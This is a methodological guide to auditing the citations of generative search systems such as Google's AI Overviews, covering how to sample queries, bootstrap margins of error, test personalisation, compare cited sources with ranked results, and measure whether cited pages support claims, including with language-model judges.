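Most audits make claims about a kind of question, such as health questions, and not about one query. Repeating one query a thousand times gives a precise figure for that query and says almost nothing about the others. If an auditor asks Q questions R times each, the variance of the average citation rate (the square of its standard error) is:

V = B/Q + W/(QR)

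B is the variance between questions in their true citation rates, and W is the average variance between runs of the same question. More runs reduce only the second term. Suppose that a source's average rate is 0.4 and that the rate differs between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then B is 0.09 and W is 0.15, and an auditor who can afford 1,000 answers has these choices:

| Questions | Runs of each | Margin |
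|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | ±0.19 |
| 100 | 10 | ±0.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 | ±0.03 |

With ten questions, even a million runs of each would leave the margin at ±0.19. An auditor who treated the 1,000 answers as independent would report ±0.03 in all three cases.

Questions do differ this much in practice. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.3 with web search answered 16 questions ten times each. Its answers to four of the questions never included citations. For estimating how common such questions are, those 40 answers are little better than four answers, one per question. In the July test by Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, differences between questions accounted for 69% of the variation in stability, while topic, system and country together accounted for less than 5%. Questions the researchers wrote themselves also got more stable answers than questions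 from existing datasets, so an audit that uses only invented questions may overstate a system's consistency.

Repeats are still necessary when the audit is about consistency itself, or when a single question matters a great deal, such as whether a search about suicide brings up a helpline. Otherwise, two or three runs of each question are usually enough to estimate W, and the rest of the budget can go to new questions.

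### Calculating the margin by query

The bootstrap estimates a margin of error by resampling the data the auditor already has. For an audit of 100 questions with three runs each, the auditor draws 100 questions at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some questions come up more than once and others not at all. The auditor keeps all three answers to each drawn question and calculates the result from this new sample. The auditor repeats the process about 2,000 times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

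Drawing individual answers or citations instead would make the margin too narrow, because answers to the same question are not independent, and neither are citations in the same answer, which the system chose together. If the list contains several rewordings of each question, the auditor should draw whole groups of rewordings.

To compare two websites or two systems, the auditor should calculate the difference within each new sample, because a difference can be statistically significant even when the two intervals overlap. In Sielinski's example, *Tom's Guide* had 9.5% of OpenAI's citations on running gear, with an interval of about 5.5% to 12.5%, and *Runner's World* had 6.0%, with an interval of 4% to 8%. Sielinski concludes from the overlap that the two are indistinguishable. The overlap doesn't prove this, but the conclusion probably holds because the margin on the difference is roughly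 four points, slightly more than the gap of 3.5.

The bootstrap also can't account for changes that the data doesn't contain. On the first of nine days, Gemini gave *National Geographic* 3.2% of its citations on bird feeders, with an interval of 2.4% to 4.2%, but the nine-day average was 0.5%. The first day's sample had about 200 answers, so its size was not the problem. An auditor who wants to make a claim about a month has to collect answers throughout the month.

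### Testing personalisation when the control accounts disagree

Hannak and colleagues could measure personalisation in ranked results with one pair of identical accounts, because the two usually saw nearly the same links. In generative search, identical accounts might share only 40% of their sources. If a Republican's account and a Democrat's account share 35%, comparing one identical pair with one Republican–Democrat pair can't show whether politics or chance explains the five-point difference.

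An auditor therefore needs several accounts in each group, all asking the same questions at the same time. D, the same measure used to compare an API with the interface people use, then measures the effect of politics. If the average similarity is 0.40 between two Republican accounts, 0.42 between two Democratic accounts and 0.35 between a Republican and a Democratic account, then D is (0.40 + 0.42) / 2 − 0.35 = 0.06.

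To check whether 0.06 could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the labels "Republican" and "Democrat" among the accounts and recalculates D many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a D as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The auditor has to shuffle whole accounts, because all the answers from one account share its history. With three accounts in each group, there are only ten ways to divide them, so no result could pass the 5% test. Four accounts in each group allow 35 divisions, which is just enough for a result to pass.

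Busch-Geertsema and colleagues used this method to compare Germany with the United States. D averaged no more than 0.04 on any system, but it exceeded 0.10 for 42 of the 600 combinations of question and system. After shuffling, no combination exceeded 0.10. An auditor who looked only at the average would have concluded that the country hardly matters.

Averages over people can hide effects in the same way. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of the social network X with 1,120 accounts, each operated by a language model according to one of 14 personas. Each persona had 80 accounts, which the researchers divided at random between a baseline and three versions that changed only the age, gender or location visible to X. Averaged over all personas, these changes had almost no effect. Within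 individual personas, there were about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce, and they went in different directions. The same design would suit a search audit, but studying subgroups requires enough accounts in each one.

Similarity scores can show that two groups get different sources, but not what the difference is. To identify the difference, the auditor has to compare something specific, such as how often each group sees a certain newspaper. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50% requires about 385 independent answers per group. Audits that collect many answers from each account may need more.

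### What should an auditor save?

Once a company retires a model, nobody can rerun the audit, so other researchers can check only what the auditor saved. They need the exact text of each query, any earlier turns, the time, the location, the device and whether the account was logged in. They also need the model's full version name and settings. Kirsten and colleagues list the dated versions of GPT-4o they used, along with the temperature, the limit on answer length and the amount of web text the model received. Consumer products often hide the version, so auditors have to rely on the time and any label on the page instead.

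Auditors should keep the raw answers as well as the processed data. Schulte and colleagues found that 889 of ChatGPT's apparent citations were links to OpenAI's own image server, and could remove them because they still had the addresses. They also advise using the same collection method throughout, and they limited their own analysis to one period to avoid mixing ChatGPT data from the API and the interface. Auditors should also keep failed runs and refusals, because researchers may reasonably disagree about which to count. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues excluded 653 failed runs but counted refusals and requests for clarification as results.

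The auditor should save the text of each cited page the same day, along with a checksum, because a linked page may change or disappear. Matching checksums show that the saved text stayed the same, but different ones may reflect only a new advert or timestamp. Sielinski's checksums for *Runner's World* changed every day, possibly for that reason. Copyright may prevent an auditor from publishing the saved pages, but other researchers could inspect them on request.

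Many audits also use a language model to label the answers, and that model will be retired too. The archive should therefore include the model's version, its instructions, every label it assigned, and a sample of those labels that people have checked. Two people checked 180 of the lists that GPT-4.1 mini had extracted for Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, and found errors in 1.1% of them.

If the old and new models are both available, the auditor should run the same questions on both at the same time. The web is then the same for both, so a consistent difference must come from the new model or from other changes the company made with it.

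## How do the sources cited in answers differ from ranked results?

An AI Overview and Google's ranked results appear on the same page in response to the same query, so an auditor can compare their links without worrying about differences in timing or location. Most of the links differ. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues compared AI Overviews, ranked results and the Gemini API on 7,439 queries for which all three returned sources:

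| | Jaccard | RBO |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews and ranked results | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Gemini and ranked results | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Each product returned about nine sources per query, so a Jaccard similarity of 0.18 means an overview and the ranked results typically shared two or three pages. AI Overviews and Gemini had the least in common, even though a Gemini model generates both. The overlap between overviews and ranked results was smallest for shopping keywords (0.08) and largest for debate questions (0.24), such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights. Random variation between runs can't explain overlap this low, since two runs of the same query had a Jaccard similarity of 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.78 for ranked results.

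### Why do the overlap figures vary so much?

Published figures for the overlap between AI Overviews and ranked results run from 17% to 70%, partly because researchers use different denominators. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna et al., 2026) reports the overlap for about 3,600 health questions sent to Google in September 2026. The overviews cited 23,657 pages, the top five ranked results contained 14,443, and 6,412 pages were in both sets. The overviews therefore cited 44.4% of the top results, which is the figure that matters to a publisher with a high-ranking page. For someone asking where an overview's evidence comes from, the relevant figure is the share of cited pages that were top results, which was only 27.1%. The Jaccard similarity, which divides the shared pages by all the pages in either set, is 0.20.

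The figures also depend on how far down the ranked results the researchers looked. Two audits measured the share of domains cited in AI Overviews that were missing from the ranked results:

| Ranked results included | Xu and colleagues | Kirsten and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 68.5% | – |
| Top 10 | 52.0% | 53% |
| Whole first page | 29.8% | – |
| Top 100 | – | 27% |

The audits found similar results for the top ten, even though they used different queries and were run half a year apart. The 29.8% figure is much lower because Xu and colleagues saved every link on the first page, about 32 per page, including videos and social media posts.

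Counting pages instead of domains gives a lower overlap. Kirsten and colleagues found that more than 40% of the pages linked in AI Overviews were outside the top 100 results, compared with 27% of the domains. For example, an overview about weedkiller might cite a veterinary college's page on poisoning in dogs, while the ranked results include the same college's page on garden safety, so the two lists share a domain but no page. Large platforms widen this gap because any two YouTube videos count as a match by domain. Domains are the better unit for studying which publishers gain or lose, but whether readers are being pointed to the same evidence is better judged by comparing pages.

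Links in AI Overviews can end in a text fragment, a piece of code that makes the browser jump to a particular passage. An auditor who doesn't remove these fragments before counting pages will count the same page twice.

A page outside the top 100 may still have ranked highly for a different query. Ahrefs, a company that sells search data, suggests that query fan-out explains the low overlap, according to the trade site Search Engine Journal. On this explanation, Google cites the pages that appear most often across the results of its queries. If one of those queries was "how long does weedkiller take to dry", the cited page could have been the top result for it. Google hasn't confirmed this explanation. Auditors can test it on systems that disclose their queries by running each query through ordinary search and comparing the citations with the combined results. They can't do this for AI Overviews,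 because Google doesn't show the queries behind them.

Publishers' choices also lower the overlap. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, that Google's ranked results and AI Overviews both used for at least 20 queries. All 21 block Google-Extended, a crawler label that websites can refuse to keep Gemini from training on their content or citing it. Google says the block doesn't affect AI Overviews, but the overviews also cited blocking sites less often than ranked results included them, which the researchers don't explain.

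### How much overlap should an auditor expect?

Good search systems can return different pages, as Google and Bing do, so low overlap is not in itself a fault. Grossman and colleagues compared the two engines' ranked results on 100 queries and found an average RBO of 0.14. By that measure, AI Overviews (0.23) and Gemini (0.21) are both closer to Google's ranked results than Bing is. The Bing figure is less precise because it comes from a much smaller sample, but only a large error would change the conclusion.

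For many questions, dozens of pages contain the same correct answer, and a system has to pick about ten. Two systems could choose entirely different pages and serve the reader equally well, or they could both choose the same bad pages.

An auditor needs at least two reference points to interpret an overlap score. Repeated runs of the same system show how much agreement is possible, which for Google is an RBO of 0.69 for AI Overviews and 0.86 for ranked results. Comparison with a rival engine shows how much agreement to expect from systems built separately for the same purpose. A score of 0.23 is far below the agreement between repeated runs and slightly above the agreement with a rival engine. Google evidently selects sources for its overviews differently, but the score can't show whether that way is worse.

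An auditor has to measure the quality of the cited sources that differ from the ranked results. Xu and colleagues rated the credibility of sources on a scale from 0 to 1. Sources in AI Overviews that were absent from the first page of results averaged 0.757, while those that also appeared there averaged 0.724. In that audit, at least, going beyond the first page didn't lower the average credibility.

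### Do AI Overviews favour obscure websites?

Grossman and colleagues measured popularity with Tranco, a website ranking built for academic research. The 1,000 most popular sites supplied 37.8% of the sources in ranked results, 36.5% in AI Overviews and 27.9% in Gemini. The gap was much larger for the source listed first, which came from one of those sites for 52.7% of queries in ranked results, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Kirsten and colleagues also used Tranco and found that the top 1,000 sites accounted for 38% of domains across all sources in ranked results and 34% in AI Overviews, a small gap like the one Grossman and colleagues found between those two.

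Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, reached the opposite conclusion. They sent 11,372 queries to Google from up to 243 countries in 2024 and 2025, and found that AI Overviews linked to the top 1,000 sites more often than ranked results did. They measured popularity with a list from Cisco, which counts how often devices on its network look up each web address. Devices also do this when nobody has opened a page, so the list is a rougher guide to readership. They also report that overviews linked less often to sites outside the top million, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that 23.3% of the domains in overviews were missing from Cisco's list, compared with 21.2% of those in ranked results. They may have weighted queries differently in the two calculations.

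In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the five most common websites received 20.0% of citations in AI Overviews but 47.0% of first-page links. Overviews could therefore cite fairly popular sites and still spread their citations across more sites than the first page did.

Popularity is also not a good measure of quality, since a hospital's website may have far fewer visitors than a celebrity news site. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Gemini were both less likely than ranked results to cite government and educational institutions, which seems more worrying than a difference in popularity. They were not significantly more likely to cite sites with security threats.

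### Are the sources more or less credible?

Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited fewer highly credible sources than ranked results and more sources of low credibility. Xu and colleagues found the reverse, with an average credibility of 0.732 for sources in overviews and 0.611 for links on the first page. The audits differ in almost every respect:

| | Aral and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
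|---|---|---|
| Queries | mostly general questions from public datasets | trending searches, about half on sport |
| Dates | October 2024 to November 2025 | March to April 2026 |
| Location | up to 243 countries | United States |
| Rating | high, or medium and low combined | a score from 0 to 1 |
| Overview sources with a rating | 18.7% | 60.4% |
| Ranked results with a rating | 20.8% | 48.6% |

The choice of ranked links explains a good deal. Half of the first-page links that Xu and colleagues collected went to social media, video sites and forums, compared with 14% of the citations in AI Overviews. Such sites tend to score badly: Facebook gets 0.407, while Reuters gets 1. When the researchers compared overviews with only the highest-ranked links, the advantage disappeared:

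| Ranked links included | AI Overview sources | Ranked links |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

(The scores for overviews vary slightly because each row includes only queries with a rated link on both sides.)

When higher positions get more weight, the result depends on p, the assumed chance that a reader continues to the next link. Ranked results scored 0.016 higher at p = 0.5, and overviews scored 0.021 higher at p = 0.8. People mostly read the first few results, so the top rows of the table are probably the fairer comparison. In those rows, AI Overviews appear to cite sources that are about as credible as the links a reader would otherwise have opened, or slightly less credible.

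The rating scale can also change which set of sources looks more credible. Aral and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news sources, and merged its medium and low categories. Suppose that 80% of ranked results have high credibility, 10% medium and 10% low, while an overview's sources are 75% high and 25% medium. With the categories merged, the overview looks worse, because 25% of its sources fall below the top category, compared with 20% of the ranked results. But if high counts as 1, medium as 0.5 and low as 0, the overview has the better average, at 0.875 against 0.85.

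The scale can't fully explain the difference, though. Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with the same website's factuality ratings, and overviews still scored higher. But a measure based on how news sites link to one another showed no significant difference.

In these repeated tests, the measured advantage for overviews also depended heavily on which domains had a rating. Xu and colleagues limited each test to domains covered by both their main scale and the alternative. On the main scale, the advantage was 0.133 across the domains that Media Bias/Fact Check also rated, but only 0.005 across those that also had a link-based score. Both figures use the main scale, so the difference must come from the selection of domains.

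It is possible to work out what the unrated domains would have to look like to reverse the main result. If unrated domains score u on average for overviews and v for the first page, the two overall averages are:

overviews: 0.604 × 0.732 + 0.396 × u

first page: 0.486 × 0.611 + 0.514 × v

If u and v are equal, overviews stay ahead at any value. If u is 0.5, v would have to be above 0.67 for the result to reverse. That is possible, because some unrated links go to official sites such as nfl.com, but many go to social media. The full-page result is therefore fairly safe. Aral and colleagues had no rating for about four-fifths of the domains on either side, so a modest difference among the unrated domains could overturn their finding.

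Two other audits are consistent with the view that overviews do worse when compared with the top results. For questions about American politicians, Grossman and colleagues found that 11.4% of the sources in AI Overviews had medium or low credibility, compared with 10.6% in ranked results and 15.0% in Gemini. However, only about half of the sources had a rating, and the gap between AI Overviews and ranked results was only 0.8 percentage points.

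Agnoli and colleagues scored individual health pages instead of whole websites. They compared the pages cited in AI Overviews with the top five results on six criteria, such as whether a page names a qualified author, lists its references and discloses funding. The cited pages scored lower on four of the six. They came more often from commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less often from sources such as the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service.

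This avoids the problem of unrated domains, but the criteria measure a page's presentation, not its accuracy. Government and academic publishers automatically pass the authority criterion, so part of the result is just a count of such publishers. The scoring program agreed with people on 84% of judgments, but this check covered only three questions.

These findings don't show whether overviews have improved over time. Google moved AI Overviews to Gemini 3 in January 2026, between the audit by Aral and colleagues and the one by Xu and colleagues. Separating the effect of the date from that of the queries would require rerunning the older queries and scoring the results on the same scale.

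### How many cited pages did an AI write?

A website's credibility score doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote a particular page. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions on health, politics and the environment to the public websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 73% of them, and ran it through Pangram, which estimates whether an AI wrote a text. Pangram classified 16% of the readable pages as AI-generated.

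The shares for individual chatbots were 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The paper describes these as shares of all the pages each chatbot cited, including unreadable ones, so they aren't directly comparable with the 16%.

Detectors make two kinds of error, and an auditor who knows how often each occurs can correct for them. If a detector flags a share a of pages, catches a share s of the AI-generated ones and wrongly flags a share f of the human-written ones, the true share is:

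π = (a − f) / (s − f)

Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 200 texts that people had written before 2022, and it flagged none of them. They also tested it on 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material, and it missed 31.4%. If Pangram detects 68.6% of AI-generated pages (s = 0.686) and has no false alarms (f = 0), the true share would be 0.16 / 0.686, or 23%. But finding no errors in 200 texts is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 1.5%. If that were the rate and Pangram detected every AI-generated page, the true share would be 15%.

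Even this range depends on how closely the test texts resemble the cited pages. The 105 articles came from news, entertainment, lifestyle and technology sites, and some may have had human authors. People also now use AI to polish their own writing, and the texts from before 2022 include no such writing. Reddit and a US government archive of medical papers were among the sites with the most flagged pages. A flagged paper in that archive could be a real study whose authors had help with their English, so a page flagged as AI-generated isn't necessarily unreliable. It's also unknown whether AI wrote any of the unreadable pages. If it wrote none of them, the flagged share of all cited pages would fall to 12%.

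The 16% figure also has no baseline. Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't collect ranked results for the same questions, so their audit can't show whether chatbots cite AI-generated pages more often than search engines list them. Such pages might be just as common on the web as a whole.

In *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared the sources cited in AI Overviews with ranked results. They studied "Your Money or Your Life" queries, Google's term for subjects such as health and finance where bad information can do serious harm. Overviews cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, even when the pages had the same rank. Most of the difference came from cited pages that were not among the retrieved results.

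This is better evidence that citation selection favours AI-generated pages, but it doesn't show that the system cites them because they are AI-generated. They may differ from other pages of the same rank in other ways, such as being newer or more likely to answer a question in the first sentence. Pages from outside the retrieved results also have no rank to adjust for, which is a problem when they account for most of the difference.

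Detector errors affect a comparison between cited pages and ranked results differently from a single percentage. If the error rates are the same for both groups, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (s − f), the detector's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. At the rates from the Pangram tests, errors would shrink the gap by about a third but could not create one. If the detector wrongly flags plain, formulaic prose more often, and overviews favour pages written that way, errors could create a false gap. An auditor should therefore test the detector separately on each group.

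### Which list metrics still work?

Jaccard similarity needs only two sets, so it works for citations. It measures overlap in the sources two products display, not in the evidence they used, because Strauss and colleagues showed that systems often read pages they don't cite. The score also depends on the lengths of the lists. An overview with three citations can't score above 0.3 against ten ranked results, even if all three are among them. The share of citations found in the ranked results doesn't have this limit, so auditors should report it as well.

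RBO needs a meaningful order, and citations may not have one. Google's sample answer about Euro 2024 cites Al Jazeera for its first sentence and UEFA for its second. A list in order of appearance would put Al Jazeera first, but that wouldn't mean Google considered it more relevant or relied on it more. Search Engine Journal's *Google Clarifies* reports that Google gives all the links in an AI Overview the same position in Search Console, which shows website owners how their pages perform in search, so the fifth citation isn't recorded as ranking below the first. This reporting rule doesn't prove that the order is arbitrary. The Australian research centre ADM+S has suggested that Google could rank the cited sources by authority, to strengthen accountability and fairness.

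An auditor can check whether citation order is related to the ranking by shuffling the citations in each answer many times and recalculating their rank-biased overlap (RBO) with the ranked results. If the real order scores no higher than the shuffled ones, RBO adds nothing to Jaccard similarity. If it scores clearly higher, the citation order follows the ranking to some extent, though this doesn't show which sources the generator relied on. RBO remains useful for comparing two runs of the same product, because it measures how stable the display is.

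Average credibility can also be measured for cited sources, provided that the auditor reports how many sources have no rating and doesn't apply position weights from ranked lists. AI Overviews show three sources by default and hide the rest behind a button, according to Grossman and colleagues. The most informative comparison is therefore probably between those three and the first three ranked results, with a separate figure for the full lists.

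## Do the cited pages support what the answer says?

Suppose two AI Overviews about the weedkiller cite the same manufacturer, vet and newspaper, but one tells owners to keep dogs off the lawn for two hours and the other tells them two days. Any comparison of their sources would score them the same. To find out whether the cited pages support either instruction, the auditor has to compare the text of the overviews with those pages.

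Auditors break an answer into claims, each a single factual assertion that they can check on its own. If an overview makes 13 factual statements and one is wrong, auditors who judged it as a whole would either miss the error or reject the other 12 statements too. Even a sentence can be too large to judge as a whole, because it may combine a date from one page with a price from another.

### Citation recall and citation precision

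Citation recall is the share of claims that the citations support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Take a short answer with four claims:

| Claim | Cited pages | Cited pages that support it |
|---|---|---|
| The product is safe for dogs once it is dry | manufacturer | manufacturer |
| It dries in about two hours | manufacturer, forum, newspaper | manufacturer |
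| Dogs that lick it while it is wet may vomit | vet | vet |
| Most dogs recover within a day | none | none |

citation recall = supported claims / all claims = 3/4 = 75%

citation precision = supporting citations / all citations = 3/5 = 60%

Precision and recall reflect different faults. If the company removed the forum and newspaper links, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 75%. If it attached every page to every claim, recall could only rise, but precision would probably fall, and the reader would have to search four pages for each fact. If an auditor reports only one measure, the company can easily improve its score without improving the answer. Leaving uncited claims out of the calculation also makes the system look better than it is, and here it would raise recall to 100%.

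The usual historical starting point is *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) by Liu, Zhang and Liang. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), by Seo, Jeong and colleagues, reports that 51.5% of the statements in that audit were fully supported. Grossman and colleagues cite 25% as the share of citations that don't support their sentence. The products have changed completely since then, so these numbers mainly show how poor early citations were.

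### How to check 98,020 claims

Xu and colleagues checked the AI Overviews from their March and April 2026 audit with Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a model from xAI. They used it for two separate tasks and set the temperature to zero to make the results easier to reproduce.

The model first extracted the claims by splitting compound sentences, replacing pronouns with names so that each claim made sense alone, and dropping headings and duplicates. One overview about the 2026 NFL Draft, where American football teams pick new players, yielded 13 claims, including when the first round would start and that ABC would broadcast the event. The model left out ESPN, which the overview also named as a broadcaster.

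Two people reviewed the claims from 100 overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, half of them because they were unclear out of context, and none stated anything that was absent from the overview. However, the reviewers also found 273 facts that the model had missed. The extractor's recall, meaning the share of an overview's facts that it found, was therefore 1,355 / (1,355 + 273), or 83%. (This measures the auditor's software and is unrelated to citation recall.)

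The model then received the numbered claims along with the text of the cited pages. It gave each claim one of five labels and had to supply the evidence for its choice:

| Label | Meaning | Example from the audit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | a page states the claim directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | the pages support it only loosely | the 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. (a page gave that time for 2025) | 4.4% |
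| Ambiguous | the pages disagree | the film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (one page had 2023) | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | a page contradicts it | the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the pages described a flyby) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | no page mentions it | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues counted the last three labels as unsupported, which gives 11.0% of 98,020 claims. The retrieved text did not address 7.0% of claims. For another 4.1%, a page contradicted the claim or the pages conflicted. (The parts exceed the total slightly because of rounding.)

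The headline figure would rise to 15.4% if Vague claims were counted as unsupported, and fall to 9.6% if Ambiguous claims were counted as supported. A larger share of overviews, 58%, contained at least one unsupported claim. If unsupported claims were spread randomly, with 13 claims per overview, about 78% of overviews would contain at least one, so these claims cluster to some extent. In 205 overviews, fewer than half of the claims were supported.

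The facts that the extractor missed add uncertainty. If a share u of them lacked support, the rate for all facts would be:

0.832 × 11.0% + 0.168 × u

The result is 9.2% if every missed fact had support and 14.2% if 30% of them lacked it. Nobody has checked which is closer to the truth. The ESPN case suggests that the extractor can drop items from lists, and there is no obvious reason for those items to be less well supported than the rest.

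Two people also reviewed 100 of the labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with the model on 98. They did not overturn any Ambiguous, Incorrect or Omitted labels, so most of the claims that the model flagged probably deserved it. The review tells us much less about the claims that the model passed. One of the 20 Clear labels was too generous, and with a sample that small, the true error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 24%. If 5% of the 82,933 Clear claims lacked support, the unsupported share would rise from 11.0% to 15.3%, although it wouldn't change if the mistakes only confused Clear with Vague. An auditor who wants an accurate total should take a larger share of the review sample from the most common label.

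### Do credible sources lead to better support?

Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.045) between the credibility of an overview's sources and how well those sources support its claims. This may be partly because the credibility scores rate whole websites and were missing for about 40% of citations. There is also little reason to expect a strong relationship. For example, a reputable newspaper's article on Coachella doesn't support a claim about AXS if it never mentions AXS.

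Seo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different design. In the spring of 2026, they put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, to ten models with web search from five companies. They gave each citation one score for fidelity, meaning how well the passage in the answer reflected the cited page, and another for whether that type of source suited the subject. A forum post, for example, may be a good source on programming but a bad one on medicine.

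| | Citations that failed on fidelity | Citations to unsuitable sources |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% |
| All ten models | 30.6% | 27.1% |

GPT-5 cited official institutions far more often than Claude Haiku did, but its answers reflected them less faithfully. Individual citations show a weaker form of the same pattern. The published shares imply that about 24% of citations to unsuitable sources failed on fidelity, compared with about 33% of the others. The difference between citations may only reflect the mix of models. It may also arise because a blog post that makes exactly the right claim is easy to find and repeat, while a health agency's page covers the subject without containing the detail in the answer.

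The gap between companies may be partly due to differences in their APIs. Anthropic and Google return the passage that each citation covers. OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity only place a marker in the text, so the researchers used two sentences around each marker as the passage. If one of those sentences came from a different source, a good citation could look worse than it was.

Seo and colleagues also counted failures differently from Xu and colleagues. Seo's fidelity scale has five levels, and only the bottom two, "misattributed" and "fabricated", count as failures. A citation whose page states the opposite of the claim gets the middle score and passes. Seo's 30.6% would therefore be higher under the rules Xu used to get 11.0%.

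### What if the auditor can't read the page?

Auditors need the text of a cited page to check whether it supports the answer, but many websites block automated visitors. Seo and colleagues failed to download 41.7% of the addresses in their dataset, which accounted for 36.8% of the citations. The failures were concentrated on certain kinds of website, with about 68% of forum and question-and-answer pages failing and 55% of social media pages and blogs.

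After also removing unusable passages, such as fragments of code, the researchers could judge 60% of the citations. If an auditor can judge a share r of the citations and finds a failure rate f among them, the failure rate for all citations lies between r × f and r × f + (1 − r), which here is between 18% and 58%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the citations that could not be judged could change the result considerably. Seo and colleagues describe their failure rates as conservative lower bounds because forums and blogs are often unsuitable sources. That argument works for suitability but not for fidelity, since an answer can accurately reflect a forum post.

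How auditors treat unreadable pages affects the result. Seo and colleagues dropped the affected citations. Xu and colleagues did not download social media or video pages, but kept the claims of any overview that also cited a readable page. In such an overview, a claim supported only by a YouTube video would therefore have counted as Omitted.

To see how much this mattered, Xu and colleagues assumed that social media pages supported every Incorrect or Omitted claim in the overviews that cited such pages. This lowered the unsupported share from 11.0% to about 5.3%, which they call a floor. Under their own labels, the floor should be about 6.7%, because only the Omitted claims could become supported. If a video supported an Incorrect claim that another page contradicted, the label would change to Ambiguous, which still counts as unsupported.

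Pages can also change before the auditor reads them. Only 48% of the claims in the Climate category had support, by far the lowest of any topic. Many of those queries were about the day's weather, and Google takes temperatures and rain forecasts from live data feeds. By the time the crawler reached the cited weather page, often hours or days later, the figures had changed. The overviews had probably been right when Google displayed them. School closures caused the same problem on a smaller scale.

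A dead link is different because the reader can't open the page either. Depending on the model, between 2.1% and 15.5% of the citations that Seo and colleagues collected led to pages that no longer existed, and the rate exceeded 14% for both Google models. One answer about climate change cited a major US government assessment at a web address the government had shut down months earlier. An auditor should count dead links as failures and report separately the pages that a person could open but a crawler could not. Checking a few hundred failed downloads by hand would be enough to estimate how many fall into each group.

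### Can a language model judge citations?

No team could read 98,020 claims against eight pages each, so large audits use language models as judges. Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on a small sample. They often report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Seo and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap OpenAI model, and measured a kappa of 0.86 for fidelity on 200 citations.

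A judge's random mistakes partly cancel out, but mistakes it shares with the system under test don't. Suppose an overview states from parametric memory that Spain won Euro 2024 and cites a page about the stadium. A judge model that has memorized the same fact may mark the claim as supported without finding it on the page, so the audit misses the error. Using a judge from another company, as Xu and colleagues did when they had Grok check Google's answers, reduces the risk only a little, because all large models have memorized many of the same facts.

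An auditor can test whether a judge relies on memory by taking pages that support a claim, deleting the supporting sentence, and running the judge again. If the judge still finds support, it is relying on memory. A harder version of the test changes the sentence to contradict the claim, for example by naming England as the winner.

A judge might also favour models from its own family. Most of Seo and colleagues' validation sample was 14 citations per model, far too few to reveal a moderate bias towards one company. But OpenAI's GPT-5 had one of the worse fidelity scores, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

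When the errors are known, the auditor can correct for them. For their audit of medical AI Overviews, Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a small model that its developers trained to check text against source documents. They compared it with people on 100 statements. Of the 67 that people judged to be supported, HallOumi agreed on 51, or 76.1%. Of the other 33, it wrongly passed three, or 9.1%. It found support for 47.1% of statements in the full audit. The correction is the same one that applies to detectors of AI-written text:

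(0.471 − 0.091) / (0.761 − 0.091) = 0.567

After correction, the best estimate is that 56.7% of the statements had support, with a 95% interval of 45.3% to 68.6%. The uncorrected figure has a much narrower interval, 46.1% to 48.2%, because it comes from 12,175 statements and leaves out the uncertainty from the 100 that people checked. Checking another few hundred statements by hand would narrow the corrected interval, but doubling the number of overviews would hardly change it.

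### Does any cited page count, or only the one attached?

The corrected estimate implies that about 43% of cited statements in medical overviews lacked support, roughly four times the rate Xu and colleagues found. Agnoli and colleagues took their questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. They suggest that the rates differ because the earlier queries were simpler and the judge was different.

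| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | trending searches | detailed health questions |
| Unit | single claim | paragraph or bullet point |
| Pages checked | every page that the overview cites | only those attached to the statement |
| Advice to the reader | left out | included |
| Unreadable pages | can turn a supported claim into an Omitted one | statement left out unless another attached page supports it |
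| Supported | 89.0% | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

Neither the difficulty of the questions nor their subject seems to explain much of the gap. Support fell only from 52.2% for the simplest health questions to 46.3% for the most complex, and it was 49.9% for short questions without follow-ups. Health had the best support of any topic in the earlier audit, at 94.8%, although that figure came from only 74 overviews. Correcting for the judge closes about ten points of the gap.

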